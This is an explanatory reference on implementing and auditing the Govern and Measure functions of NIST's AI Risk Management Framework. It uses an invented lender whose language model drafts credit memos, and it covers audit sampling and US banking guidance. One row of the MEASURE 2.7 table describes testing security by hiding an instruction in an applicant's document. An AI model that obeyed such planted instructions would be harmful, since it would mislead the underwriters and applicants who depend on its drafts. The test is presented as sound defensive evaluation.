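# Implementing and Auditing the Measure and Govern Functions of AI Risk Management Frameworks

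## The framework, its four functions and the vocabulary of auditing

The AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, is a voluntary guide to finding, testing and handling the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published version 1.0 in January 2023 for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI. The framework divides the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and accountability, and Measure covers the testing and tracking of its AI systems. In an audit, someone who did not do this work checks whether it was done and how well.

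### Origin and legal status

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The provision, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, gave NIST two years from 1 January 2021 to work on a voluntary framework with other public and private bodies. NIST had to supply methods for building trustworthy AI systems and for assessing and mitigating their risks. It also had to set common definitions for properties such as safety, robustness and fairness, and it could not require anyone to use a particular product. Elsewhere, the provision lists auditing among the research subjects that NIST's director "may" support, which left work on audit methods to NIST's discretion.

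NIST drafted the framework in public. Its *AI RMF Development* (2021) lists a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December, two drafts in 2022 and a series of workshops. NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), it is meant to be "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". A hospital, a lender and a software company can all work from the same text, and each can leave out what does not suit it. The framework does not set up inspections, certification or penalties. A customer or regulator can still require its use, but the obligation then comes from the contract or the rule.

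NIST (2026) released a draft successor to version 1.0, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment in December 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI under an executive order of September 2026. Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that the order reuses the existing legal definition of AI.

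### Functions, categories and subcategories

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the working part of the document, is a set of four tables, one for each function. Each function has categories, and each category has subcategories, which are short numbered statements of an outcome. GOVERN 1, for example, covers having risk policies in place across the organisation. GOVERN 1.6, one of its seven subcategories, covers having the means to keep an inventory of AI systems. The Core has 19 categories and 72 subcategories in all.

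| Function | Subject | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles, accountability, culture, suppliers | 6 | 19 |
| Map | A system's purpose, setting and likely impacts | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Metrics, testing, tracking of risks over time | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Priorities, responses, incidents, shutdown | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

To make these concrete, suppose a consumer lender runs 140 AI systems, from fraud filters to a website chatbot. One is a language model that reads a loan applicant's file and drafts a credit-decision memo. A human underwriter reads the memo, corrects it if necessary, and decides whether to lend.

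Under Govern, the lender's leadership decides who is accountable for AI risk, what the company's policies are, how staff train for their duties and how the company deals with suppliers. It also decides how much risk is acceptable, which NIST calls risk tolerance.

Map means understanding one system in its setting. For the memo system, this involves writing down what the memos are for, who reads them, whom a bad memo could hurt and what information the model cannot be relied on to have. NIST expects an organisation to finish Map knowing enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead with the system.

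Under Measure, the lender chooses metrics for the risks it has mapped, then tests the system both before release and while it is in use. NIST calls this work TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). Most of Measure's 22 subcategories are in the category MEASURE 2, which covers the properties NIST considers part of a trustworthy AI system, including reliability, safety, security, transparency, explainability, privacy and the control of harmful bias.

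In the Manage function, the lender acts on the results. It ranks the risks, decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and prepares for incidents, including the possibility that it will have to switch the system off.

An organisation can apply Map, Measure and Manage to a single system at a single stage of its life, whereas Govern applies to the whole organisation all the time. The lender therefore needs one set of Govern arrangements, but potentially 140 sets for the other three functions. Those functions have 53 subcategories, so a lender that applied every one to every system would have 7,420 separate outcomes to achieve and demonstrate. No company of ordinary size would do that, and NIST does not expect it, since users may select categories and subcategories according to their resources. Deciding which systems get all 53 is part of Govern. GOVERN 1.3 calls for a process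 for setting the level of risk management according to the organisation's risk tolerance.

The same dependence appears in the other tables. Suppose the lender's leadership will accept a wrong figure in at most one memo in a hundred. The lender documents that tolerance under MAP 1.5. Under MEASURE 2.6, which concerns safety, a team has to show that the risk remaining in a system "does not exceed the risk tolerance". If the lender treats misstated figures as a safety risk, its testers compare the error rate they find with the one-in-a-hundred limit. Under MANAGE 1.1, someone then decides whether deployment should proceed. Setting the limit is a Govern decision, and if the leadership never made it, the testers can still report an error rate, but nobody can say whether it is too high.

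NIST does not prescribe an order beyond this. It assumes that most users will set up Govern first, then move to Map, and then to Measure or Manage, returning to each function as the system and its surroundings change.

### The Playbook and the Generative AI Profile

Seventy-two statements of outcome leave open what anyone should do on Monday morning. NIST published two companions that go further.

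The AI RMF Playbook is an online collection of suggested actions for each subcategory, and its first complete version dates from 30 March 2023. NIST describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps" and tells organisations to use as many or as few suggestions as they like. The suggestions are vague partly on purpose. NIST's *Playbook FAQ* explains that they are "specific but not too granular", to avoid being prescriptive, and that they are not a complete list. This is sensible for a document that has to serve every industry, but an auditor who finds that the lender skipped a suggestion has not found a breach.

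The second companion is a profile, NIST's word for a version of the framework fitted to a particular setting or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks that such systems create or make worse. Tech Policy Press's *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* counted more than 200 suggested actions for managing them. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page, another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure, had reached the concept note stage in April 2026.

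Several of the twelve risks apply directly to the lender's memos. Confabulation is when a model confidently presents false content, such as a salary that appears nowhere in the applicant's file. Human-AI configuration includes over-reliance, which here would be an underwriter who stops checking memos because the last fifty were fine. The profile also covers harmful bias, leaks of personal data, and third-party components whose origins the buyer cannot trace. NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was already empirical evidence in 2024, and warned that the science of AI measurement was "generally immature".

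### Audit, assurance and certification

People in AI governance often use these three words interchangeably. In an audit, someone gathers evidence, compares it with a stated criterion and reports how closely the evidence meets it. Without a criterion, it is a review or an investigation, which may be useful but cannot end in a pass or a fail.

Assurance is broader than auditing and covers any work that gives people good reason to trust a claim. An audit is one way to provide it, and a test report or an expert review can also provide it. Accountants grade assurance by strength. Reasonable assurance requires enough work for the practitioner to state that a claim is correct in all important respects. Limited assurance requires less work, and the practitioner states only that they found nothing to suggest the claim was wrong.

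Certification adds a formal decision about whether a product, person or organisation meets a published standard. A certification body carries out the check and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. Such bodies issue certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A certificate applies only to what the standard covers. A management system certificate concerns how a company runs its affairs, and a well-run company can still have a model that gets salaries wrong.

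Who does the checking also matters. In a first-party check, the organisation examines itself, as when the lender's internal audit department looks at the memo system. In a second-party check, a customer examines a supplier. For example, the lender might send staff to inspect the company that sold it the language model. A third-party audit is carried out by a body independent of both the organisation examined and its customers, such as a certification body or a government audit office. An internal auditor may know the systems far better than any outsider, but is less independent because the company being examined pays their salary.

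Under MEASURE 1.3, regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". The lender can meet this by having the fraud team examine the memo system. NIST says independent review can make testing more effective and reduce bias and conflicts of interest, but no subcategory requires an outside audit.

### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

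Auditors mostly examine controls, which are the specific, repeatable actions or technical limits an organisation uses to try to reach an outcome. They assess the design and operating effectiveness of each control separately. Design effectiveness is whether the control would achieve its aim if people carried it out as written. Operating effectiveness is whether records show that people did so over a period.

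The lender might require underwriters to compare every income figure in a draft memo with the applicant's payslip before signing. An auditor testing the rule's design asks whether it would catch an invented salary. It would if the payslip is in the file, but it would not catch a debt that the memo leaves out. An auditor testing its operation checks the system log for 60 memos signed in the past year. The log shows that the underwriter opened the payslip before signing in 48 cases, and it has no record of this in the other 12. The rule is reasonable for its purpose, but staff did not follow it in a fifth of the sampled cases.

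The distinction matters in the AI RMF because much of Govern asks only whether something exists. Nine of its 19 subcategories say that policies, processes or mechanisms "are in place", which an auditor can often confirm by reading a document. One category, GOVERN 1, says the policies should also be "implemented effectively", and the auditor needs the 60 memos to check that.

### Four conditions for auditability

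Whether outsiders can audit Govern and Measure depends on which claims they are checking. This reference uses its own working test, which does not come from NIST or any other standards body. A claim is auditable if it meets four conditions: there is a criterion definite enough that the claim could fail it, the organisation has kept the evidence, the auditor can access that evidence, and a second auditor would reach the same finding. The test applies to individual claims, not whole companies, and does not determine whether a claim is true. For example, the claim "No memo last year contained an error" could be auditable but false.

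A criterion is definite if some possible state of affairs would violate it. "The register lists every AI system in use" qualifies, because an auditor could disprove it by finding an unlisted system. The "safety-first mindset" in GOVERN 4.1 does not qualify until the lender translates it into observable behaviour. NIST (2023) leaves the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgment, so the criterion usually has to come from the organisation itself, or else from a law or another standard. The weakness of self-made criteria is that an auditor can confirm, for example, that the lender kept within its limit of one bad memo in a hundred without judging whether that limit is acceptable for people applying for loans.

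Evidence has to exist at the time of the audit, which can be hard to ensure for AI systems. To reconstruct how one memo came about, an auditor would need the applicant's documents, the instructions given to the model, the model's exact version, the draft it produced and the underwriter's changes. If the lender stores only the final memo, and the supplier has updated the model twice since, the auditor can't reconstruct that decision. The framework's text helps somewhat, because 14 of Measure's 22 subcategories include the word "documented", but none of them specifies how long the documentation must be kept.

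Auditors may lack access to evidence even when it has been retained in full. The lender's supplier may hold the test results for the language model and regard them as trade secrets. Applicants' files contain personal data that the lender may not be free to show to everyone. NIST tells organisations to weigh transparency against the need to protect proprietary information. The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Documents and a few interviews may be enough to check a claim about policy, while checking a claim about error rates may require running the system again on cases the auditor chooses.

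People are most likely to take the last condition, agreement between auditors, for granted. To check it, two competent auditors work separately from the same criterion and the same evidence, and someone compares their findings. The raw rate of agreement overstates their consistency because some agreement happens by chance. If each auditor passed nine controls in ten at random, they would still agree 82% of the time, with 81% from passing the same control (0.9 × 0.9) and 1% from failing the same one (0.1 × 0.1). Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance. If two auditors who each pass 90% of controls agree on 91% of them, their kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A low kappa means that the lender's result depends on which auditor it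 gets. Even a high kappa does not prove the auditors right, since two auditors with the same training can make the same mistake.

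## What Govern asks for and how it becomes controls

Govern's 19 subcategories contain no numbers or deadlines, so an organisation that adopts them has to write its own rules, which an auditor then checks it against. Getting from NIST's wording to an audit finding takes four steps. The organisation starts from an outcome, designs a control to achieve it, and keeps the record the control produces. The auditor then tests that record.

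### GOVERN 1 to 6

GOVERN 1 covers the rules for risk management. Under GOVERN 1.1, an organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that apply to its AI. US credit law, for instance, entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the rejection. If a model makes up a reason in a draft memo and an underwriter copies it into the rejection letter, the lender has given the applicant a false reason. To control this risk, the lender could start by listing the systems that can affect those reasons and naming a manager for each.

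GOVERN 1.3 ties the amount of work on each system to the organisation's risk tolerance. The lender could rank its 140 systems by how badly a failure would hurt a customer. If 12 of them, including the memo system, rank as high-risk and only those get all 53 subcategories of Map, Measure and Manage, the lender has 636 outcomes to demonstrate instead of 7,420. The other 128 systems get a shorter review.

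Under GOVERN 1.6, the organisation has a way to inventory its AI systems and gives that work resources in line with its risk priorities. Much of Govern depends on this inventory, since nobody can assign an owner or a shutdown plan to a system they don't know about. The subcategory doesn't define what counts as one system. If three departments use the same language model for different jobs, the lender can list it once or three times. Three entries are more useful because the harm from a wrong answer depends on the job, but either rule works if the lender chooses it before the auditor starts counting systems.

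GOVERN 2 concerns accountability. Under GOVERN 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and an auditor can look for their signatures. GOVERN 2.1 is harder to check because roles must be both documented and, in NIST's words, "clear to individuals and teams throughout the organization". An organisation chart can show that roles are documented. To test whether they are clear, the auditor could ask ten underwriters separately whom they would tell about an invented salary, and compare the answers. GOVERN 2.2 extends training to partners as well as staff, so a contractor who handles the lender's overflow applications needs it too.

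Under GOVERN 3.1, a team with varied backgrounds, disciplines and experience informs decisions about AI risk. GOVERN 3.2 covers the division of work between people and AI, including who oversees the system. Whether the lender's underwriters can check every memo depends partly on how much time they have. An underwriter who has to sign 80 memos in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. If it takes ten minutes to compare a memo properly with the applicant's documents, the control has a design fault that underwriters can't fix by being more diligent.

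GOVERN 4 is about culture, and GOVERN 4.3 is easier to audit than the "safety-first mindset" of GOVERN 4.1 because it covers practices for testing, spotting incidents and sharing information. Suppose the lender asks underwriters to report every figure the model invents, and the incident register shows two reports in a year. That could mean the model rarely invents figures or underwriters rarely report them. The memo system's edit log can help show which. If underwriters deleted invented figures from 30 memos that year, 28 incidents went unreported.

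GOVERN 5 covers feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system. Under GOVERN 5.1, the organisation collects and weighs this feedback. Under GOVERN 5.2, the team regularly builds "adjudicated" feedback into the system, meaning feedback that someone has reviewed and ruled on. For the lender, feedback could include complaints from rejected applicants. A complaints inbox is evidence for GOVERN 5.1 but not for GOVERN 5.2.

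GOVERN 6 covers suppliers. GOVERN 6.1 concerns policies on the risks from other companies' software and data, including intellectual property infringement. Under these policies, the lender would decide what to require in its contract with the language model's supplier, such as notice before a version change and access to test results. GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency processes for when a high-risk outside system or data source fails. The lender may plan for underwriters to write memos by hand. That plan made sense when the lender adopted the model, but it will not work if half the underwriters have since been let go.

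### From an outcome to an audit test

The table shows one subcategory from each category at each of the four steps. The invented lender chose all the controls, and another lender could choose different ones.

| Outcome | Control | Record | Audit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.6: inventory | Every system needs a register entry and a signed approval before launch | Register and dated approvals | Compare the register with purchase and cloud records, then sample the approvals |
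| GOVERN 2.2: training | Underwriters pass a test on memo errors before they get a login | Test scores and login dates | Look for logins that came before a pass |
| GOVERN 3.2: human oversight | Underwriters compare income figures with payslips before signing | System log | Sample signed memos and look for the comparison |
| GOVERN 4.3: incidents | Staff report each invented figure within one working day | Incident register | Compare the register with corrections in the edit log |
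| GOVERN 5.2: outside feedback | A panel rules on every complaint about a memo within 30 days | Complaints, rulings and change requests | Follow 20 complaints from receipt to ruling, and the upheld ones to a change in the system |
| GOVERN 6.2: supplier failure | Staff work without the model for one day a year | Drill report | Check the date and whether staff cleared that day's applications |

A claim usually becomes easier to check at each step, but it also becomes narrower. The aim of GOVERN 2.2 is that people can do their jobs properly. The lender's control is a test, the record is a score, and the auditor's finding is that nobody logged in without a pass. An underwriter may pass the test in January and miss an invented debt in June. The auditor would still be right to report that the control operated, but that finding doesn't show that the underwriters are competent. A careful auditor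 therefore names both the control tested and the subcategory it serves.

### The three lines

Many companies divide this work among three groups, which auditors call the three lines model. The first line is the operating teams, which build or use the systems and are responsible for the risks. The second line is a risk function that sets the rules and challenges the operating teams. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board so that it does not answer to the managers it examines.

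US banking guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) set out this arrangement for large banks, distinguishing front line units, independent risk management and internal audit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted them in 2014 in response to the financial crisis. Under the guidelines, a bank should keep a formal, written risk governance framework designed by its independent risk managers, according to the OCC's *1557-0321 Heightened Standards NPR Supporting Statement Filed with OMB*.

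At the lender, the credit department would enter the memo system in the register, train the underwriters and report incidents. The risk function would decide which systems belong in the register and could refuse a launch. Internal audit would check whether the register was complete. If the credit department is busy and the risk function fills in the register for it, the risk function can no longer challenge the entries independently, leaving only internal audit to do so. None of Govern's subcategories mentions the three lines, so a company could adopt the whole function and still leave one team to write, run and check the same control.

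All three groups also work for the same employer, so even the third line is a first-party check. Government examiners provide an outside check on banks, and the OCC's examiner handbook *Internal and External Audits* includes a part on assessing a bank's audit functions. Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reported that risk managers warned that the US was substituting auditors for supervisors and that this could compromise independence. If examiners accept internal audit's report instead of looking for themselves, the final check on the lender is done by its own employees.

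### Auditing the lender's inventory

The inventory shows how these pieces fit together. The lender's register lists 126 AI systems, and its policy requires every system in use to appear there with a signed approval. The auditor asks whether the register is complete and whether someone approved the systems on it.

An auditor can't find missing entries by reading the register, so the auditor starts with the lender's invoices and cloud bills. They show that the lender pays for 100 AI systems. Ten of these are not in the register, including a call-transcription tool that the collections team bought on a company card. Even one missing system would refute the claim that the register is complete. Government auditors have also found incomplete inventories at US federal agencies.

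The auditor can also estimate how many systems are missing from both sources. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Here, the register contained 90% of the systems in the payment records. If it also contains 90% of all the lender's systems, the total is 126 / 0.9, or 140. The two sources together contain 136 different systems, so an estimated four are in neither.

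This is correct for the invented lender, but in practice the method would probably give too low a figure. It assumes that a system's chance of being in the register doesn't depend on whether it left a payment record. A team that buys software through the proper channels is more likely to register it, while a free tool used in a browser can be missing from both lists.

For the second question, the auditor picks 25 of the 126 registered systems at random and finds a signed approval, dated before launch, for each one. This is a clean result, but it does not prove that all 126 have approvals. Suppose that a share p of the systems lacks one. The chance of picking 25 systems without hitting an exception is then about (1 − p)^25. To find the highest exception rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, the auditor sets that chance to 5% and solves for p:

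p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

The true exception rate could be as high as about 11%. The formula assumes an infinitely long register, so it slightly overstates the limit here. An exact calculation for 126 systems gives a limit of 12 systems without approval, or 9.5%. For a very long register, the auditor would need to sample 59 systems and find every one approved to lower the limit to 5%, or 299 to lower it to 1%.

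These limits apply only to systems in the register, because the auditor drew the sample from it. If the 14 unregistered systems also had no approvals, a tenth of the lender's AI ran without approval, and the sample of 25 could not have revealed it. The order of the tests therefore matters, because an auditor who samples approvals without first checking that the register is complete can give a clean report that covers only the systems most likely to comply.

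### The Treasury's version for financial firms

The lender had to invent its controls, but US financial firms can now start from a more detailed framework. The Treasury announced the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework on 18 February 2026, together with a shared glossary of AI terms, according to Vixio's *United States Advances Artificial Intelligence Governance Architecture for Financial Services*. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop the framework, and it contains 230 control objectives, according to Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*. KPMG describes these as an extension of NIST's functions, categories and subcategories. There are about three, on average, for each of NIST's 72 subcategories. A control objective is more specific than an outcome, but it only states what a control should achieve, so the firm still has to design the control.

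A firm does not have to start with all 230 objectives. It first fills in a questionnaire that identifies its stage of AI adoption: Initial, Minimal, Evolving or Embedded. According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, the stage depends on how much AI affects the business, how the firm has implemented it and how far it can scale. The firm then uses a matrix to find the objectives for its stage, and a guidebook and reference guide to put controls in place and document them. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* presents the stages as a way for a firm to match its risk management to its use of AI.

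Auditors benefit mainly from the controls' detail. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that many of the controls correspond to particular system behaviours, assigned owners and evidence "expected to withstand audit and supervisory review". This helps with two of the four conditions for auditability: a definite criterion and evidence that exists when the auditor arrives. It helps less with the other two, since a longer list of objectives does not give auditors access to a supplier's files or ensure that two auditors agree.

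The questionnaire is also a weak point, because firms fill it in themselves. A firm that places itself one stage too low gets objectives that do not match its use of AI, and could truthfully report meeting all of them. An auditor should therefore check the stage before checking any controls, and the completed inventory is the obvious evidence. Upkeep is also a problem. KPMG lists SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, among the references that inform the framework, but regulators replaced that guidance two months after the Treasury's announcement.

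### Which AI the 2026 model-risk guidance covers

Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from relying on a model that is wrong or that people misuse. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the 2011 guidance on managing this risk led banks to invest heavily in documentation and regular validation, and banks applied it more rigidly than regulators intended. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a shorter and looser replacement.

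The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), this excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. The regulators also excluded generative AI and agentic AI (which takes actions such as starting a payment) because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

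If the lender is a national bank, the guidance covers its statistical credit score and a fraud filter that uses machine learning to estimate the probability of fraud. It does not cover a rule that rejects every application without an identity document, or the memo system, although the memo system may influence a loan decision as much as the credit score does. In April, the regulators said they planned to request information on how banks use AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes.

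Even for the models it covers, the guidance gives an auditor little to enforce. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. According to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, the regulators also now put the quality of a review above the reviewer's place in the organisation, which affects who may do it. A good reviewer inside the credit department may well find more errors than a poor one outside it. But the change makes auditing harder, because an auditor can verify a reporting line from an organisation chart but has to redo part of a review to judge its quality.

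### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the federal government's new term for AI. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out, and it has sixteen components grouped under six pillars.

| Pillar | Components |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use |
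| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | Human oversight; cybersecurity; privacy; data governance; legal compliance; model risk management |
| Oversight | Human oversight; governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

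Human oversight and cybersecurity each come under two pillars, so the table has 18 entries for the sixteen components.

Several components of the OCC's supervisory framework make Govern's outcomes more specific. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes, for example, an inventory that could link each system's permitted uses to its owner, origin, degree of autonomy and monitoring arrangements. GOVERN 1.6 lists none of these fields. The OCC also distinguishes two forms of human oversight, which GOVERN 3.2 leaves to the organisation. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while a human on the loop watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The lender's underwriter is in the loop. An auditor would look for approvals from a human in the loop, and for evidence that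 a human on the loop could have stopped the system in time.

The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. A bank may classify a use by its possible consequences, how much agency it gives the AI and how much human oversight it has, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The lender's memo system also only produces drafts, but they inform credit decisions about applicants, so it belongs in a higher tier than a tool that uses the same model to tidy up meeting notes.

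Auditability and internal audit come under the assurance pillar, which is meant to provide evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". This means the same as operating effectiveness. The OCC groups the two components with testing and supplier risk, and so treats evidence that a control still works as separate from the control itself.

The OCC departs from NIST on risk tolerance. It does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI, and it says examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category. The lender could then base its limit on wrong figures in memos on its existing limits for credit or operational risk. This is sensible, because an applicant is no better off if a human made the mistake. However, an auditor would have to look for the limit in documents that may never mention AI.

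All this detail has little legal force. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to use it to assess themselves. Examiners can use it to decide what to ask, but it is not a test that banks pass or fail. New standards from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Examiners now concentrate on material financial risks and give less attention to process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called for regulators to drop such limits because they could obstruct oversight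 of growing AI-related risks. Govern consists largely of process and documentation, so a bank could neglect much of it without criticism from examiners until it loses money.

### Whether documents are enough

An auditor cannot confirm that a company meets Govern just by reading its policies, because a signed policy is evidence of a control's design but not of its operation. Reading can be enough to show that a company falls short, since much of Govern concerns whether a policy exists. If the lender has no procedure for retiring AI systems, for example, it has not met GOVERN 1.7, whatever its staff say in interviews.

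The case for documents is stronger if they include records as well as policies, because a record is created when something actually happens, while a policy only states what should happen. The inventory audit used only documents and still found ten missing systems, because the finance department had kept the invoices for reasons unrelated to AI. Such records are good evidence because nobody made them to impress an auditor. Records that a team writes about its own compliance deserve less trust, especially if someone can fill them in the week before the audit.

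Even an honest record may only state that something was done, without giving evidence. The OCC discloses in a footnote to its framework that AI helped prepare the document and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. Readers would need the drafts and edits to confirm that the review took place, and they would have to look for mistakes the reviewer should have caught to judge how good the review was.

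Checking everything this closely would be expensive, and some of Govern's requirements do not warrant it. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) proposed three levels of bank supervision. Automated monitoring would handle checklists and documentation requirements, continuous monitoring would draw on banks' risk reports and internal audit work, and full examinations would focus on the higher risks. The lender's internal auditors could divide their time similarly, reading the paperwork for most of the 140 systems and testing how controls operate for the 12 high-risk ones.

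For those 12, the auditor can't settle every question from files. The lender's register may name a human owner for every AI agent, but the auditor has to phone that person to learn whether they know they are responsible and whether they could switch the agent off. Human oversight is harder to check in the memo system, where the log records that an underwriter opened the payslip before signing, but not whether the underwriter read it. To find out, the auditor could plant a wrong salary in 40 practice memos, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many the underwriters catch. If they catch 31, the check stops roughly three-quarters of such errors under those conditions. This measurement would give the lender information about its human oversight that isn't in its policy or its log.

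## What Measure asks for and how a measurement is built

Planting errors in practice memos measures how well the underwriters check the AI system, but most of Measure concerns the system itself. The function's four categories cover choosing metrics, testing the system, tracking its risks over time and collecting feedback on the measurements. As with Govern, the lender has to set its own criteria, here by deciding what to count, in which cases, and the maximum count it will accept.

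### Choosing and reviewing metrics

Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation selects metrics for the risks it found under Map, starting with the most significant. It also documents the risks that, in NIST's words, "will not – or cannot – be measured". The lender can't yet measure how ten years of reading AI drafts affect an underwriter's judgment, because nobody has read them for that long. It could measure whether underwriters miss more errors late in the day, and if it doesn't, the reason is probably cost. An auditor can challenge that decision, but can't fault the lender for not measuring the ten-year effect when no method exists.

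The list of unmeasured risks makes MEASURE 1.1 one of the easier subcategories to audit. If the lender mapped 14 risks for the memo system, each needs either a metric or a written reason for not having one. If nine have metrics and three have reasons, the lender has overlooked two. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook page for this function, also suggests setting acceptable limits for performance, planning what to do if the system exceeds them, and recording the metrics the organisation considered but did not use. This record makes it harder for a team to count errors in five ways and report only the lowest rate.

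Metrics can also stop being suitable. Under MEASURE 1.2, the organisation regularly reviews its metrics and the effectiveness of its controls. The Playbook suggests assessing external validity, the extent to which a result from one setting holds in another. If the lender tested the memo system on car loans and now offers home-improvement loans too, the old error rate may not apply to the new loans.

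Under MEASURE 1.3, people other than the front-line developers help assess the system. NIST suggests checking whether these assessors have the independence, standing and resources to do the work, and whether they have an incentive to find risks. The lender's fraud team may know nothing about how the developers built the memo system, but it is a poor choice of assessor if its bonus depends on the number of AI launches.

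### Testing the system

MEASURE 2 has 13 subcategories. The right-hand column gives one thing the lender could do for each.

| Subcategory | Subject | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Records of test sets, metrics and tools | Keep the test files, scoring rule and model version |
| 2.2 | Evaluations that involve people | Get underwriters' consent, and include new staff as well as experienced ones |
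| 2.3 | Performance in conditions like those of real use | Test with the blurred payslip photos that applicants send |
| 2.4 | Monitoring in production | Check a sample of memos every month |
| 2.5 | Validity and reliability | Report the error rate and name the loan types outside the test |
| 2.6 | Safety | Check that the system stops if a payslip is missing |
| 2.7 | Security and resilience | Hide an instruction in an applicant's document and see whether the draft changes |
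| 2.8 | Transparency and accountability | Check that underwriters can find out who is responsible for the system |
| 2.9 | Explanation and interpretation | Check that each reason in a memo refers to a page in the file |
| 2.10 | Privacy | Look for one applicant's data in another's memo |
| 2.11 | Fairness and bias | Compare error rates between groups of applicants |
| 2.12 | Environmental impact | Estimate the electricity per memo |
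| 2.13 | Effectiveness of the testing | Count the errors that applicants found and the tests missed |

Some of these subcategories demand more than others. Under MEASURE 2.5 and 2.6, the organisation has to demonstrate that its system is valid, reliable and safe, so a bad enough result means it has not achieved the outcome. For security, privacy, bias and environmental impact, it only has to examine the subject and document what it finds. The lender could find that the memo system makes twice as many errors for applicants over 60, document this and still meet MEASURE 2.11. Any remedy would come under Manage, so an auditor who looks only at Measure could pass a system with a serious bias if the bias was well documented.

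### Tracking risks and collecting feedback

A test before release covers only the risks someone thought of. MEASURE 3.1 calls for staff, methods and documentation to track existing, unanticipated and emerging risks, based partly on how the system performs in use. MEASURE 3.2 covers risks that are hard to assess or have no metric yet, but the organisation only has to "consider" ways of tracking them. The lender could watch for over-reliance indirectly, for example by tracking how long underwriters spend on each memo. A fall from six minutes to three might mean they have stopped checking or just become quicker, but it is at least a reason to run the planted-error test again.

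Under MEASURE 3.3, users and affected communities can report problems and appeal against outcomes, and the organisation includes this feedback in its metrics. GOVERN 5 does not mention including feedback in metrics. If an applicant successfully appeals against a false reason that the lender's tests missed, the case belongs in the error count and probably in the next test set.

Under MEASURE 4, people who know the setting assess whether the measurements make sense. Domain experts and users help choose the methods (MEASURE 4.1) and interpret the results (MEASURE 4.2). The organisation then documents measurable improvements or declines, using field data and consultations (MEASURE 4.3). This work overlaps with MEASURE 1.2 and 2.13, so one good review could provide evidence for all of them.

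Acting on this feedback can make trends harder to follow. Suppose underwriters point out that "insufficient income" is useless as a reason when the real problem was irregular income, and the lender starts counting it as an error in those cases. The error rate may then rise from 2% to 3.5% even though the system has not changed. The lender should rescore some old memos under the new rule to separate a change in the system from the change in definition.

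### From a harm to a test

One way to turn a risk into a number has nine steps: harm, property, indicator, test set, scoring rule, uncertainty, threshold, decision and monitoring.

The harm here is that a rejected applicant receives a false reason. Someone who hears that their debts were too high may spend a year paying them off, then be rejected again because the real problem was a short employment history. The lender might learn of such a harm from a complaint, an earlier incident or a hazard analysis. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. An error rate measures only the probability, so the lender has to judge separately how much a false reason hurts people.

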